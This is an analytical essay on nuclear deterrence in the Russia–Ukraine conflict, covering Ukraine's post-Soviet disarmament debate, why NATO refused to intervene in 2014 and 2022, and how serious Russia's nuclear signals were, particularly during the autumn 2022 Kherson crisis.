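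He next argued that a Ukrainian arsenal would deter Russia, because Russia could not rule out that a country about to lose its independence might use its nuclear weapons. Even if a surprise attack destroyed all the bombers and 90 per cent of the missiles, Ukraine would still have 13 SS-19s and 5 SS-24s, with 128 warheads between them. If only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities.

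The calculation assumes that Kyiv could launch the missiles and that they could reach their targets. If we leave out the SS-24s because of their range, 78 warheads remain and about eight get through, which would still be a catastrophe for Russia. But once the SS-19s reached the end of their service life, Ukraine would have had to build new missiles to be able to hit Moscow.

Steven Miller of Harvard answered him in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. Miller reduced the argument to the claims that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would make the region more peaceful and that they would give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee against Russia. He granted that neither claim was easy to dismiss, and set out to rebut both.

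The claim that nuclear weapons would have kept the peace is weakest for the period before Ukraine had a working arsenal. Mearsheimer accepted that Russia would "doubtless consider" a preventive war. He expected it to hold back because it could never be sure that none of the more than a thousand warheads on Ukrainian soil would be used in retaliation. But Russia ran the launch system and knew better than anyone what Kyiv could fire. Mearsheimer also warned that American hostility to a nuclear Ukraine would encourage a Russian attack, because Moscow could point to Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor, which Washington had tolerated. The United States was in fact hostile, so by his own reasoning an attack was more likely than it would have been under the policy he recommended.

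Whether nuclear weapons would have been an ultimate guarantee depends on what Ukraine would have had to deter. A threat to destroy Russian cities is believable when the alternative is national extinction, but much less so when unmarked soldiers are occupying a peninsula and Russia can reply by destroying Ukraine. Nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, or Ukrainian troops from crossing into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A working arsenal would probably have made the 2022 march on Kyiv far too dangerous for Putin, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the seizure of Crimea.

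Mearsheimer also predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever other states did, but within months Ukraine agreed to give them up. Ukrainian politicians had nevertheless liked his argument. The day after an organisation handed out translations of both articles in the Rada, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

### What Ukraine's leaders actually considered

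The surviving records suggest that Ukraine's leaders hardly discussed a permanent deterrent. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) traces their first doubts about disarming to the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the plotters sent a general to Kyiv with an ultimatum to obey or face the army. Disputes over Crimea and the fleet hardened opinion the following spring. But Budjeryn finds that even the politicians who resisted quick disarmament, including Kuchma, who was then prime minister, wanted to keep the SS-24s for a time as a political hedge rather than as a military force.

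Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general in the Rada, was one of the few who openly argued for a lasting deterrent. He thought Ukraine could afford one only by operating the weapons jointly with Russia, and suggested that the deterrent would protect Ukraine from the United States. The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most of Ukraine's leaders were trying to escape. As late as 1994, a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine under Russian operational control. Ukraine might therefore have been able to keep nuclear weapons on its territory, but it would have lost some of its independence.

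Many of the relevant files remain classified, and some of the testimony comes from interviews given more than twenty years later. In 1993 there were reports that Ukrainians had tried to interfere with the launch system, but nobody has confirmed them, and Russia had an interest in spreading alarm.

Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine lacked the habit of thinking in terms of deterrence more than it lacked technology. They note that India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs from weaker starting positions. Volodymyr Horbulin, Kuchma's security adviser, recalled the obstacle as a shortage of money and time. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since a government that did not much want a deterrent had little reason to accept poverty and isolation to get one.

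Budjeryn and Bunn record that Ash Carter, who oversaw American help with the dismantling and later became defence secretary, still thought in 2019 that the Ukrainians had "made the right choice". Pifer has also argued that Kyiv could not realistically have kept the weapons. Both men helped carry out the policy they defended, but the technical record largely supports them. Ukraine could probably have built a deterrent if Russia and the West had left it alone for most of a decade, but neither was willing to. The popular claim assumes that Ukraine would have had a finished arsenal by 2022. More likely, it would have been poorer and more isolated, with an unfinished arsenal, and Russia might have attacked it much sooner.

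### Opinion and policy in Ukraine since the invasion

When the Rada approved Ukraine's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept open the option of withdrawing. It declared in the accession law that Ukraine would regard a nuclear state's use or threat of force against its territory as "extraordinary circumstances" endangering its supreme interests, which are grounds for withdrawal under the treaty.

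Ukraine has not used that right, although public support for nuclear weapons has grown. Support for regaining nuclear status reached 49 per cent in late 2014, after the loss of Crimea, up from an earlier peak of 33 per cent in 1994. In December 2024 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found 73 per cent in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons. Support fell to 46 per cent when the question included sanctions and the loss of Western help, a choice close to the one the foreign ministry described in 1993.

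Ukraine's official policy has hardly changed. Members of the Rada proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2014, but the government reaffirmed its non-nuclear status. In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Trump that Ukraine would have to choose nuclear weapons if it could not join NATO. A month later a Ukrainian think tank argued that the country could make a crude plutonium bomb within months, and the foreign ministry answered that Ukraine remained committed to the treaty. Talk of a bomb gives Kyiv some leverage in asking for security guarantees, as delaying disarmament did in the 1990s, but it also gives Russia a pretext.

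### South Korea, Poland and the effect of American reliability

Ukraine's fate does not explain South Korean interest in nuclear weapons well, because most South Koreans already wanted a national arsenal before the full-scale invasion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent in favour in December 2021. The Asan Institute in Seoul found 76 per cent in 2025, though the two surveys are not strictly comparable. South Koreans already had a nuclear-armed North Korea next door and doubts about whether the United States would risk its own cities for Seoul.

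South Korea's government has been more cautious than its public. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that the country might build its own weapons if the threat grew, then reaffirmed its treaty commitments that April in exchange for a greater say in American nuclear planning. In late 2025 Washington agreed to support South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and a path towards civilian enrichment. Enrichment would shorten the time South Korea needs to build a bomb, but it does not commit the country to building one.

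The timing of Poland's interest in nuclear weapons suggests that Washington's actions prompted it more than the invasion did. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025, three years after the invasion, that Poland would be safer with its own arsenal, though getting one would take a very long time. Trump had quarrelled publicly with Zelensky a week earlier and had just suspended military aid to Ukraine. In practice, Tusk responded by discussing protection by France's nuclear weapons. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered Poland and several other European countries closer involvement in French deterrence.

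The two influences are hard to separate completely, because American treatment of Ukraine is one reason allies doubt American promises. But Poland and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, which Ukraine never had. They have more reason to worry about whether it would fight a nuclear power for them than about the dangers of giving up an inherited arsenal. The South Korean polls are consistent with Mearsheimer's 1993 argument that insecurity drives states to seek the bomb and that they don't need a Ukrainian precedent to see its uses.

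Ukraine's experience may matter most to states asked to disarm. At the Harvard conference in 2019, Pifer warned that the West's weak support for Ukraine could lead such states to demand firmer commitments. Finland and Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons to give up, reacted to the 2022 invasion by joining NATO and obtained the promise of defence Ukraine had sought in the 1990s.

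## How nuclear weapons kept outside armies out in 2014 and 2022

No other government was obliged to defend Ukraine in 2014 or 2022, so each had to decide whether to fight for it, and both times they chose not to. Russia's nuclear weapons are the usual explanation, and they explain the decision in 2022 much better than the one in 2014.

### Crimea and the Donbas

Russia took Crimea before anyone could have organised its defence. Yanukovych fled Kyiv on 21 February 2014, and by the end of the month soldiers in Russian combat uniforms without insignia were seizing the peninsula. Putin denied on 3 March that they were Russian, then admitted it within weeks and decorated their commanders, as Pifer told the US Senate in *Russian Aggression against Ukraine and the West's Policy Response* (2015). Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. According to the Atlantic Council, Putin later said the operation's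 success had surprised even him.

An outside army therefore had less than four weeks to arrive. It would have landed on a peninsula where Russia already kept a fleet and thousands of troops, and where Ukraine's garrison hardly fired a shot. In public, Washington never seriously considered sending troops. TIME's *Obama Officials Threaten Punishment for Putin, Downplay Military Option* reported that in the first days of March officials spoke of economic and diplomatic penalties but did not suggest military involvement. On 19 March President Barack Obama said, "We are not going to be getting into a military excursion in Ukraine." He added that fighting Russia "would not be good for Ukraine, either", as The Hill's *Obama's promise* reported.

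A year later, in a documentary on state television, Putin said that nobody could tell at first how other countries would react to the annexation. When the interviewer asked whether he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert, he replied, "We were ready to do it," according to The Irish Times' *Putin was ready for nuclear confrontation over Crimea*. GantNews reported that he called this the worst case and doubted that anyone had wanted "a world conflict".

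The remark suggests that Putin thought foreign intervention was possible. It does not explain why none came, because other governments learned of his readiness only a year later. Russia did send public signals at the time. Jyri Lavikainen, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists a snap exercise of Russia's nuclear forces in March 2014 with several test launches of intercontinental missiles, another exercise during the fighting of early 2015, and an unprecedented number of bomber patrols. But American officials were playing down military action within days of the first seizures, so these signals probably changed little.

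Foreign armies had more time to act in the Donbas. Armed separatists began seizing buildings there in April 2014. Many were local, but Russia supplied money, weapons and leaders. In Kharkiv, further north, attackers seized the opera house, apparently thinking it was the city hall. Pifer cites this as evidence that outsiders played a large part. Until late August, a foreign contingent invited by Kyiv would mostly have faced fighters whom Moscow disowned. Regular Russian units crossed the border on about 23 August. By the ceasefire of 5 September, Ukraine had reportedly lost 50 to 70 per cent of the armour it had sent to the region. The separatists and Russians took another 500 square kilometres over the next five months, and captured Debaltseve days after a second ceasefire was due to begin.

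No Western government proposed sending troops to fight at any point in that year. They argued about weapons instead.

### The argument over lethal arms, 2014–2017

By March 2015 the United States had given Ukraine more than $120 million in security assistance. In *On Transatlantic Cooperation and the Crisis in Ukraine*, a speech in Berlin, Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken (2015) said the aid included protective vests, night-vision goggles, bomb-disposal robots and radars that locate enemy artillery. Congress had authorised lethal aid in December 2014, but Obama sent none.

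Blinken had argued both for and against arming Ukraine. Late in 2014 he said that "defensive lethal equipment" might make Russia "think twice", according to The Moscow Times' *Top Official Says US Should Consider Giving Ukraine Lethal Aid*. In Berlin a few months later, he warned that any military support was likely to be "matched and then doubled and tripled and quadrupled by Russia". Bloomberg's *Russia has been doing everything possible to hide involvement in the insurgency* contrasted this warning with growing pressure on Obama from other senior advisers to start arming Ukraine.

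Obama made the fullest case against arming Ukraine in a 2016 interview with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Sees Ukraine as Putin's Client State*. Goldberg summarised it as a theory of "escalatory dominance", meaning that one side can outdo the other at every level of a conflict. In this view, Russia could answer each American weapons delivery with a larger one because it was next door to Ukraine and cared more about it than the United States did. Ukraine would end up no safer and in a bloodier war, and Washington would have to choose between backing down and joining in. Obama concluded that Ukraine was going to be "vulnerable to military domination by Russia no matter what we do".

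Supporters of lethal aid could accept that Russia would always be able to send more, because their aim was to increase the losses it would suffer by doing so. Pifer noted that most Russians did not want their army fighting in Ukraine and that the Kremlin had gone to extraordinary lengths to hide that it was. Better anti-tank weapons would have killed more Russian soldiers, leaving the Kremlin with more deaths to hide. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2015, a critic of the administration argued that Putin saw the fear of provoking him as weakness, and that the Kremlin would look for a political solution only if it knew that further fighting would bring high risks and heavy losses.

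Both sides could cite the events of August 2014. Russia sent in regular troops when the United States was supplying no weapons, so American restraint had not prevented Russian escalation. But Russia sent them just when Ukraine was winning, as Obama's theory would predict. The timing suggests that weapons could safely make the war harder for Russia only as long as they did not put Ukraine on the way to victory.

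The Trump administration approved the sale of Javelin anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in December 2017. The first batch, 210 missiles and 37 launchers for about $47 million, arrived the following spring, on the understanding that Ukraine would keep them away from the front. Russia did not respond with the doubling or quadrupling that Blinken had warned of. This is only weak evidence against his warning, because a small stock of missiles stored behind a nearly static front gave Russia little to respond to.

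Lavikainen believes that Russia's nuclear signals deterred NATO from delivering lethal aid to Ukraine in 2014 and 2015. But Obama and Blinken, who opposed such aid, argued mainly from geography, Russia's conventional forces and how much each side cared about Ukraine. Those reasons would have applied even if Russia had no nuclear weapons. Blinken also feared an "escalatory cycle" that would be hard to control, which could in principle end in the use of nuclear weapons.

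### The refusal of troops and a no-fly zone in 2022

In the months before the full-scale invasion, outside troops could have entered Ukraine without fighting. If they had been in Kyiv by February 2022, Russia would have had to choose whether to attack them. Once Russian forces were inside the country, any army coming to help would have had to attack first.

President Joe Biden ruled out sending troops on 8 December 2021, the day after a video call with Putin. When a reporter asked whether American troops might go to Ukraine to stop an invasion, he answered, "That is not on the table" (*Remarks by President Biden Before Marine One Departure*, 2021). He called the duty to defend NATO allies "sacred" but said that it did not extend to Ukraine. Instead of troops, he promised economic penalties, defensive equipment for Ukraine and reinforcements for NATO's eastern members. However, he left a small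 opening, saying that the decision would depend on what the other NATO countries were willing to do.

Two months later, in his *Interview with Lester Holt of NBC News in Culpeper, Virginia* (2022), Biden ruled out sending troops even to evacuate Americans: "That's a world war when Americans and Russians start shooting at one another." That same week, the United States withdrew about 160 military trainers from Ukraine.

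On 24 February 2022 Russian columns advanced from Belarus, Russia and Crimea, and airborne troops landed at Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv. The assault on Kyiv stalled, but in the south Russia took the city of Kherson within about a week and surrounded the port of Mariupol. Ukraine asked NATO for a no-fly zone, in which NATO aircraft would keep Russian planes and missiles out of Ukrainian skies.

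On 4 March 2022, NATO's foreign ministers refused to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Jens Stoltenberg, the alliance's secretary general, said the only way to impose one was to shoot down Russian planes, which "could end in a full-fledged war in Europe". He called the refusal a "painful decision", according to AFP's *NATO rejects calls for no-fly zone over Ukraine* (2022). Local 10's *NATO rules out policing no-fly zone over war-hit Ukraine* (2022) pointed out that Russia might also shoot down a NATO plane, which could trigger Article 5 and bring in the whole alliance.

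Three weeks later, Stoltenberg explained why NATO could not patrol and hope that Russia stayed away. Russian anti-aircraft missiles could reach the patrols from outside Ukraine, so NATO would first have to "massively attack Russian air defence systems in Russia, in Belarus and in Ukraine" (NATO, 2022). Biden was blunter about the refusal in March, saying, "Direct confrontation between NATO and Russia is World War III" (The American Presidency Project).

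### How much of this restraint nuclear weapons explain

Lavikainen calls Russia's nuclear threats the main reason NATO has not intervened. Keir Giles, writing for Chatham House in 2023, likewise thinks Western powers have tolerated Russia's conduct in Ukraine mainly because of its nuclear weapons. There are at least three other possible reasons, which neither discusses at length.

One explanation is that Ukraine was outside NATO, which made it easy for Western armies to stay out. But Western forces have intervened for non-allies before, against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait when it sent half a million troops to expel Iraq in 1991, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 on behalf of Kosovo Albanians, who belonged to no alliance.

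Another explanation is that Western governments did not care enough about Ukraine to fight for it. States often stay out of other people's wars for this reason alone. No outside army defended Iran when Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded it in 1980. In the interview in which he ruled out a rescue mission, Biden also defended leaving Afghanistan, saying that staying would have required many more troops. This suggests he was unlikely to send an army to Ukraine even if Russia had had no nuclear weapons.

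The third explanation is Russia's local strength. It accounts for a good deal in Crimea, where Russian troops were in control before anyone else could have arrived, but less in 2022, when the Russian army did far worse than almost anyone expected. Chyba writes that Russia knows it would lose a conventional war with NATO.

During 2022 Western governments committed far more money and prestige to Ukraine, and Russia's army looked steadily weaker. If low Western interest or the strength of Russia's army had been the main obstacle to intervention, support for it should have grown. Yet NATO's position on fighting Russia hardly changed. This favours the explanation that Russia's nuclear weapons deterred NATO, although the evidence is imperfect because Ukraine's successes also made a rescue less necessary.

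The leaders' statements are harder to use as evidence because they talked about a wider war more than about nuclear weapons, and the prospect of a big conventional war in Europe could have been enough to deter them. Citing "World War III" was also more respectable than admitting a lack of interest, and mentioning nuclear weapons would have shown Putin that his threats were working. Still, it is hard to see why one air clash with an opponent that NATO expected to beat would mean a world war unless that opponent could reply with nuclear weapons. Allison reads Biden's refusal to send forces as an attempt to avoid a possible nuclear war.

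Russia's nuclear weapons were probably the decisive reason NATO refused to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which it had the aircraft to do and had done elsewhere. They were one of several reasons Western governments did not send ground troops in 2022. In 2014, those governments would very likely have left Crimea to Russia even if Russia had had no nuclear weapons.

Russia's arsenal seems to have mattered more than anything Putin said about it. Biden ruled out sending troops to Ukraine in December 2021, before Russia held its large nuclear exercise on 19 February 2022 and before Putin warned outsiders on 24 February.

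### Whether announcing the limit helped Russia

Giles argues that the West gave the Kremlin "a green light" by saying it would not respond militarily. He says leaders should never tell Russia what they will not do. Biden would have lost little by staying silent, and Russian planners would have had to allow for the possibility of meeting American troops. Foreign Policy's *The Long, Destructive Shadow of Obama's Russia Doctrine* traces the mistake to the Goldberg interview, in which it argues Obama signalled that the United States would stand aside if Russia widened the war.

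These criticisms assume that Putin was unsure whether Washington would fight. By December 2021 he had seen it decline to fight in 2014, read Obama's explanation, and known that no treaty obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. He had also begun massing troops before Biden spoke. Giles himself complains that vague Western warnings of grave consequences failed before the invasion because Russia did not believe them. A vague hint about troops might well have failed for the same reason.

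There was also a case for saying openly that the United States would not intervene. Benjamin Friedman argued in Defense Priorities' *Giving Kyiv false hope harms U.S. and Ukrainian interests* (2021) that Ukraine would be worse off if it counted on troops who would not come. If Biden had hinted at intervention and then stayed out, NATO members would have had reason to doubt his promises to them. A clear limit also made accidental war less likely, because Russian commanders had less reason to mistake American military movements for the start of an attack.

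Friedman made his statement the day before Biden ruled out sending troops, and he wanted Washington to get something for its restraint. Russia was asking the United States not to do something it had no plan to do, so he thought a deal to prevent the invasion might require few concessions. Biden gave the assurance without getting anything in return. Putin probably would not have accepted such a deal, since he was demanding much more, but the failure to bargain is a better criticism of Biden than the claim that his words caused the invasion. His words probably made the invasion somewhat easier to plan. He could have said only that he had no plans to send troops.

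President Macron tried to restore some uncertainty in February 2024 by saying that sending Western troops to Ukraine could not be ruled out. French officials explained that he meant tasks such as clearing mines, cyber operations and weapons production, and that ambiguity would support deterrence. Putin answered with talk of nuclear war. Macron admitted that there was no consensus and Germany rejected the idea, and an alliance cannot easily maintain ambiguity when its members keep saying in public what they will not do.

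### Russia's restraint towards NATO

Russia has also been careful about NATO territory. On the day NATO refused to impose a no-fly zone, the alliance had more than 100 fighter jets on high alert and 200 ships at sea, according to Stickings (2022), in *Nato puts fighter jets and warships on alert*. Stoltenberg promised to defend "every inch" of allied land. Lavikainen thinks Russia has not attacked Ukraine's supply lines on NATO territory because doing so might have brought NATO into the war and so ensured Russia's defeat.

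Allison compares this mutual caution to the Cold War's "basic rule of prudence," as the political scientist Alexander George called it in 1988. Under that rule, neither superpower would start military action against the other's forces or let a regional ally drag it into a shooting war. The American and Russian militaries set up a telephone line soon after the invasion to avoid accidental clashes. In May 2022 Biden wrote that the United States would not attack Russian forces as long as Russia did not attack the United States or its allies.

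Both sides have also played down dangerous incidents. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea, and London accepted Moscow's explanation that it was a technical malfunction.

Russia has avoided an open attack on NATO even though, as Chyba notes, the alliance has far fewer shorter-range nuclear weapons than Russia, with perhaps 200 bombs, several hundred air-launched cruise missiles and a few low-yield warheads on submarines. But Russian aircraft and drones have repeatedly entered allied airspace, and in September 2025 NATO jets shot down several of the drones over Poland. Chyba suspects that Moscow is testing how much the alliance will tolerate, and he thinks even the Russians may not know exactly what holds them back.

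## Russian nuclear signals since 2022 and how serious they were

Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between 24 February 2022 and 17 December 2024, about one every eight days. Russia carried out none of them, but they varied greatly in seriousness. In the autumn of 2022, American officials were worried by more than Russian speeches.

In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Perkovich (2026) divides frightening nuclear signals into two types of words (allusions and expressed threats) and two types of action (gestures and preparations).

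### Allusions, threats, gestures and preparations

An allusion refers to a state's nuclear weapons and the damage they could do, without a specific or imminent threat to use them. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by some military activity, that the state may soon use nuclear weapons unless its opponent takes or refrains from some action.

A gesture is an action involving nuclear forces that the state wants others to notice, such as an exercise filmed for television. A preparation is a step towards using nuclear weapons. Perkovich's example is Russian soldiers taking warheads out of storage in Belarus, mounting them on Iskander short-range missiles and secretly moving the missiles to launch points.

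Perkovich judges how serious a statement is by asking whether the leader who can order a launch made or endorsed it, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state would have to act at once. An action is more serious if it is secret, hard to detect and rare, if it involves nuclear weapons themselves, and if it makes more sense as the start of an attack than as a way to protect the state's forces. Secrecy matters because a state that intended to launch would try to hide it, while a state that wanted to frighten others would want them to notice.

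Even a real change in alert status may be meant only as a signal. In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. Michael Gerson, whose history of the crisis Perkovich cites, found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike and concluded that Moscow wanted to push Beijing into negotiating.

Outsiders can rarely answer the scheme's questions about actions, because governments hide their most serious preparations best. The scheme also covers only deliberate use, so it leaves out the danger of accident and lost control that Schelling thought made nuclear threats credible.

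The figure of 135 is flawed because it gives a warning from Putin the same weight as bluster from an official who could never order a launch, and it doesn't reflect whether any weapons moved. Perkovich counts only one serious threat. He finds that most of the statements were allusions or came with symbolic gestures that didn't change Russia's forces.

Such totals also depend heavily on who is counting. National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), an anonymous and rather alarmist essay, mentions its publisher's catalogue of Russian nuclear threats, which has 111 entries for the whole period from 1999 to 2025. The amount of nuclear talk is a poor guide to the danger. Giles's Chatham House paper cites a German chronology in which Russian nuclear rhetoric began to ease in July and August 2022, just before the most dangerous weeks of the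 war. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), a study of the war's first 18 months by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Russian signalling was most intense in October 2022.

### The invasion and the alert of February 2022

Putin began alluding to nuclear weapons before the invasion. At a press conference with Macron on 8 February 2022, he conceded that NATO was far stronger than Russia overall but noted that Russia was one of the world's leading nuclear powers. On 19 February, he and Belarus's president, Aleksandr Lukashenko, watched an exercise of Russia's strategic forces. Perkovich classes the exercise as a gesture because Russia filmed it from many angles and the footage ran widely in European media.

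In his speech on the morning of the invasion, Putin, who could order a nuclear launch, clearly demanded that outsiders stay out. But the warning itself did not mention nuclear weapons, Russia had suffered no losses, and he expected to win quickly, so it counts as an allusion, though a grave one. France's foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, replied the same day that Putin should remember that NATO was a nuclear alliance too.

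On 27 February Putin publicly ordered his defence minister and chief of staff to put Russia's "deterrence forces" on a special alert, blaming Western sanctions and "aggressive statements" by NATO officials. Williams and colleagues recount that American officials told reporters they did not fully understand the order and saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture. Some experts guessed that Russia had made its command network readier to transmit a launch order, but nobody confirmed this. Giles notes that neither Russian nor foreign specialists recognised the phrase Putin used, and thinks it may have meant nothing. A year later, serious analysts were still repeating as fact that he had put his strategic weapons on "high alert".

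Perkovich rates the order as an allusion accompanied by a gesture, and not as urgent. If no forces moved, even "gesture" overstates it. There is better evidence of a change in France's nuclear forces that spring. In March, Macron sent two more missile submarines to join the one already on patrol, putting three of France's four at sea at once for the first time. France did not announce this, but Macron meant the Russians to notice.

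### The retreats of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine routed the Russian army in the Kharkiv region and recovered thousands of square kilometres within days. On 21 September Putin ordered a partial mobilisation. He said that if Russia's territorial integrity came under threat, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us", and added, "This is not a bluff."

Putin was setting a lower threshold for nuclear use than Russia's published doctrine, which then allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence" of the Russian state. On 30 September 2022 he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so under Russian law the Ukrainian army was advancing through Russian territory. When Russia lost the town of Lyman the next day, Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, called for the use of a low-yield nuclear weapon.

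Russia's worst problem was at Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since February. About 30,000 Russian troops were there with the Dnipro, about a kilometre wide, behind them, and Ukraine was shelling their crossings. If Ukraine cut them off, Putin would lose these troops as well as a city he had just annexed.

This signal was far more serious than February's when judged by Perkovich's questions. Putin had made the statement himself, his army was suffering heavy losses on land he called Russian, and he might soon have had to act or accept a disaster. The demand was the weakest element because Putin set no deadline and did not say what Ukraine had to do, although it was easy to guess that he wanted the offensives to stop.

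### What American intelligence heard

American intelligence also intercepted conversations in which senior Russian officers discussed when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The New York Times reported this on 2 November 2022, citing unnamed officials who said Putin had not taken part.

The best-known estimates of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons come from *War*, a 2024 book by the journalist Bob Woodward. According to National Security Desk, which draws on the book, the estimate rose from 5 to 10 per cent and then, as Ukraine advanced, to 50 per cent.

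The 50 per cent estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use was conditional, though people who call the crisis a coin flip tend to omit the condition. Accounts also differ on what the condition was. In Perkovich's summary of Woodward, the chance was "up to" 50 per cent if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. In National Security Desk's version, the condition was the encirclement and destruction of the army at Kherson. Ukraine was much closer to trapping the troops at Kherson than to threatening Crimea, so the overall risk depends heavily on which condition is used. If the chance of the condition being met was one in five, for example, the risk of nuclear use by this route was 10 per cent, which is still appalling.

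The estimate was a judgement about what Putin would do in a situation he had never faced. Officials who knew of the intercepts disagreed about whether the generals were expressing a real intention or doing routine contingency planning.

### Warnings to Moscow

President Biden spoke of "the prospect of Armageddon" at a fundraiser in New York on 6 October, comparing the danger to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He said Putin was "not joking" about tactical nuclear weapons, because the Russian army was doing badly. Other Western officials publicly warned of severe consequences but did not say what those would be.

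American officials delivered the more pointed warnings in private. On 21 October Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. According to the published account, Austin told Shoigu that Washington knew Russia was considering using tactical nuclear weapons. He said that any use, on any scale, would lead the United States to reconsider "all the restraints" it had observed in Ukraine, and would isolate Russia more than Russians could appreciate. When Shoigu objected to being threatened, Austin replied that he led the most powerful military in history and did not make threats.

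Austin plainly was making a threat, but his words pointed to deeper American involvement in a war that Russia was already losing, not to nuclear use. The Biden administration avoided alluding to its own nuclear weapons, and its senior officials did not even use the stock phrase "all options are on the table". Because Austin gave no details, Moscow could imagine the worst without Washington making a promise it might not want to keep.

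Two days later, on 23 October, Shoigu began calling Western defence ministers to accuse Ukraine of being about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of staff, made similar calls, Russia's ambassador complained to the UN secretary-general, and the defence ministry said it was preparing troops to operate in contaminated areas. Russia also held large nuclear exercises that week. Russian officials had made such accusations since the start of the invasion, but Williams and colleagues note that these were more frequent and better coordinated, and suggested that an attack was imminent. Western governments feared that Moscow was inventing a pretext for using a nuclear weapon itself, and publicly rejected the story.

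### India, China and the withdrawal from Kherson

India and China mattered because neither had joined the Western sanctions and Russia needed their trade to withstand them. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had told Putin in September that this was not an era of war. On 26 October, in a call Moscow had requested, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that nobody should resort to nuclear weapons, whose use "goes against the basic tenets of humanity". In early November, China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues write that neither country had publicly opposed nuclear use earlier in the war.

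Putin backed away on 27 October, telling the Valdai Club, a yearly forum for foreign policy experts, that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine made no sense politically or militarily. He also claimed that Russia had only hinted at using them in reply to statements by Western leaders. On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from the west bank of the Dnipro, and its troops crossed the river over three nights. William Burns, the director of the CIA, met his Russian counterpart in Ankara on 14 November to warn him again about the consequences of nuclear use. On 16 November the G20 group of large economies, including Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

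Austin's and Singh's calls came before Putin's retreat in the Valdai speech, so they could have influenced it. Xi's public statement and the G20 declaration came afterwards and could only have reinforced a decision already made, although Giles finds it plausible that private messages from China helped to calm Russian rhetoric.

The Russian withdrawal may have done more than any warning to prevent a nuclear strike, because it saved the army whose destruction Washington feared would provoke one. It is unknown what Putin would have done if Ukraine had trapped that army. A nuclear weapon might also have been of little use to him, since Ukrainian forces were spread out and offered few good targets, and the explosion would have been on land Russia had just annexed.

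National Security Desk says that Putin backed down because he believed Biden was willing to risk a general nuclear war. Austin's reported words don't support this, and no Russian participant has confirmed it.

### How good the evidence is

Putin's and Biden's speeches, the dirty-bomb accusations, Singh's warning, the G20 declaration and the retreat from Kherson were all public at the time. The New York Times reported on the generals' conversations while the crisis was still recent, though its sources were anonymous.

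The percentages and the wording of Austin's call became public about two years later, through people with an interest in showing that the administration had handled the crisis well. In 2024 CNN quoted unnamed officials who recalled "preparing rigorously" for a Russian nuclear strike. Burns said that year that there had been "a genuine risk of a potential use of tactical nuclear weapons" in the autumn of 2022. His is the strongest of these recollections because he put his name to it, but he too was describing American intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

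Little is known about whether Russian troops prepared nuclear weapons for use, which is the most important point. Perkovich has heard "vague allusions" to intelligence about activity that may have been preparation, but no details are public. He rates the episode as urgent in a chart that he says assumes such preparations took place. His finding that Russia made one serious threat therefore depends partly on trusting officials who have not released their evidence.

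### Whether the danger was overstated

Giles, who finished his paper in March 2023, thinks Putin was bluffing. He argues that Putin's speech of 21 September 2022 was neither new nor escalatory, since analysts had anticipated the same scenario in May, and that only habitual bluffers need to say they are not bluffing. He thinks the reports about the generals should have been slightly reassuring because they showed that Russia had considered the nuclear option and rejected it, "as evidenced by the fact that nuclear weapons have not been used". He also points out that American officials repeatedly said they saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture, and that alarm in the West served Moscow's interests.

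Giles is right that alarm helped Russia, and his scepticism fits most of the 135 statements. But his argument about the generals is weak. Russia might have held back because it had ruled out a nuclear strike, or because the disaster that would have prompted one never came. He was also writing before Burns and others described what they had feared.

Other evidence suggests that nuclear use would have been unpopular in Russia. For *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2024) worked with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, to survey 1,600 Russians about specific scenarios in June 2024. About seven in ten opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine even if holding back meant losing Crimea, and 64 per cent opposed a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea. Smetana and Onderco think such opinions have some influence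 on the Kremlin, and suggest that fear of a backlash made Putin delay mobilisation. But he ordered it once his army was in serious trouble, in the same speech in which he said he was not bluffing.

The danger that Russia would use nuclear weapons was probably real in autumn 2022, and greater than at any other known point in the war. Only a few governments could know how great it was, and even they may not.

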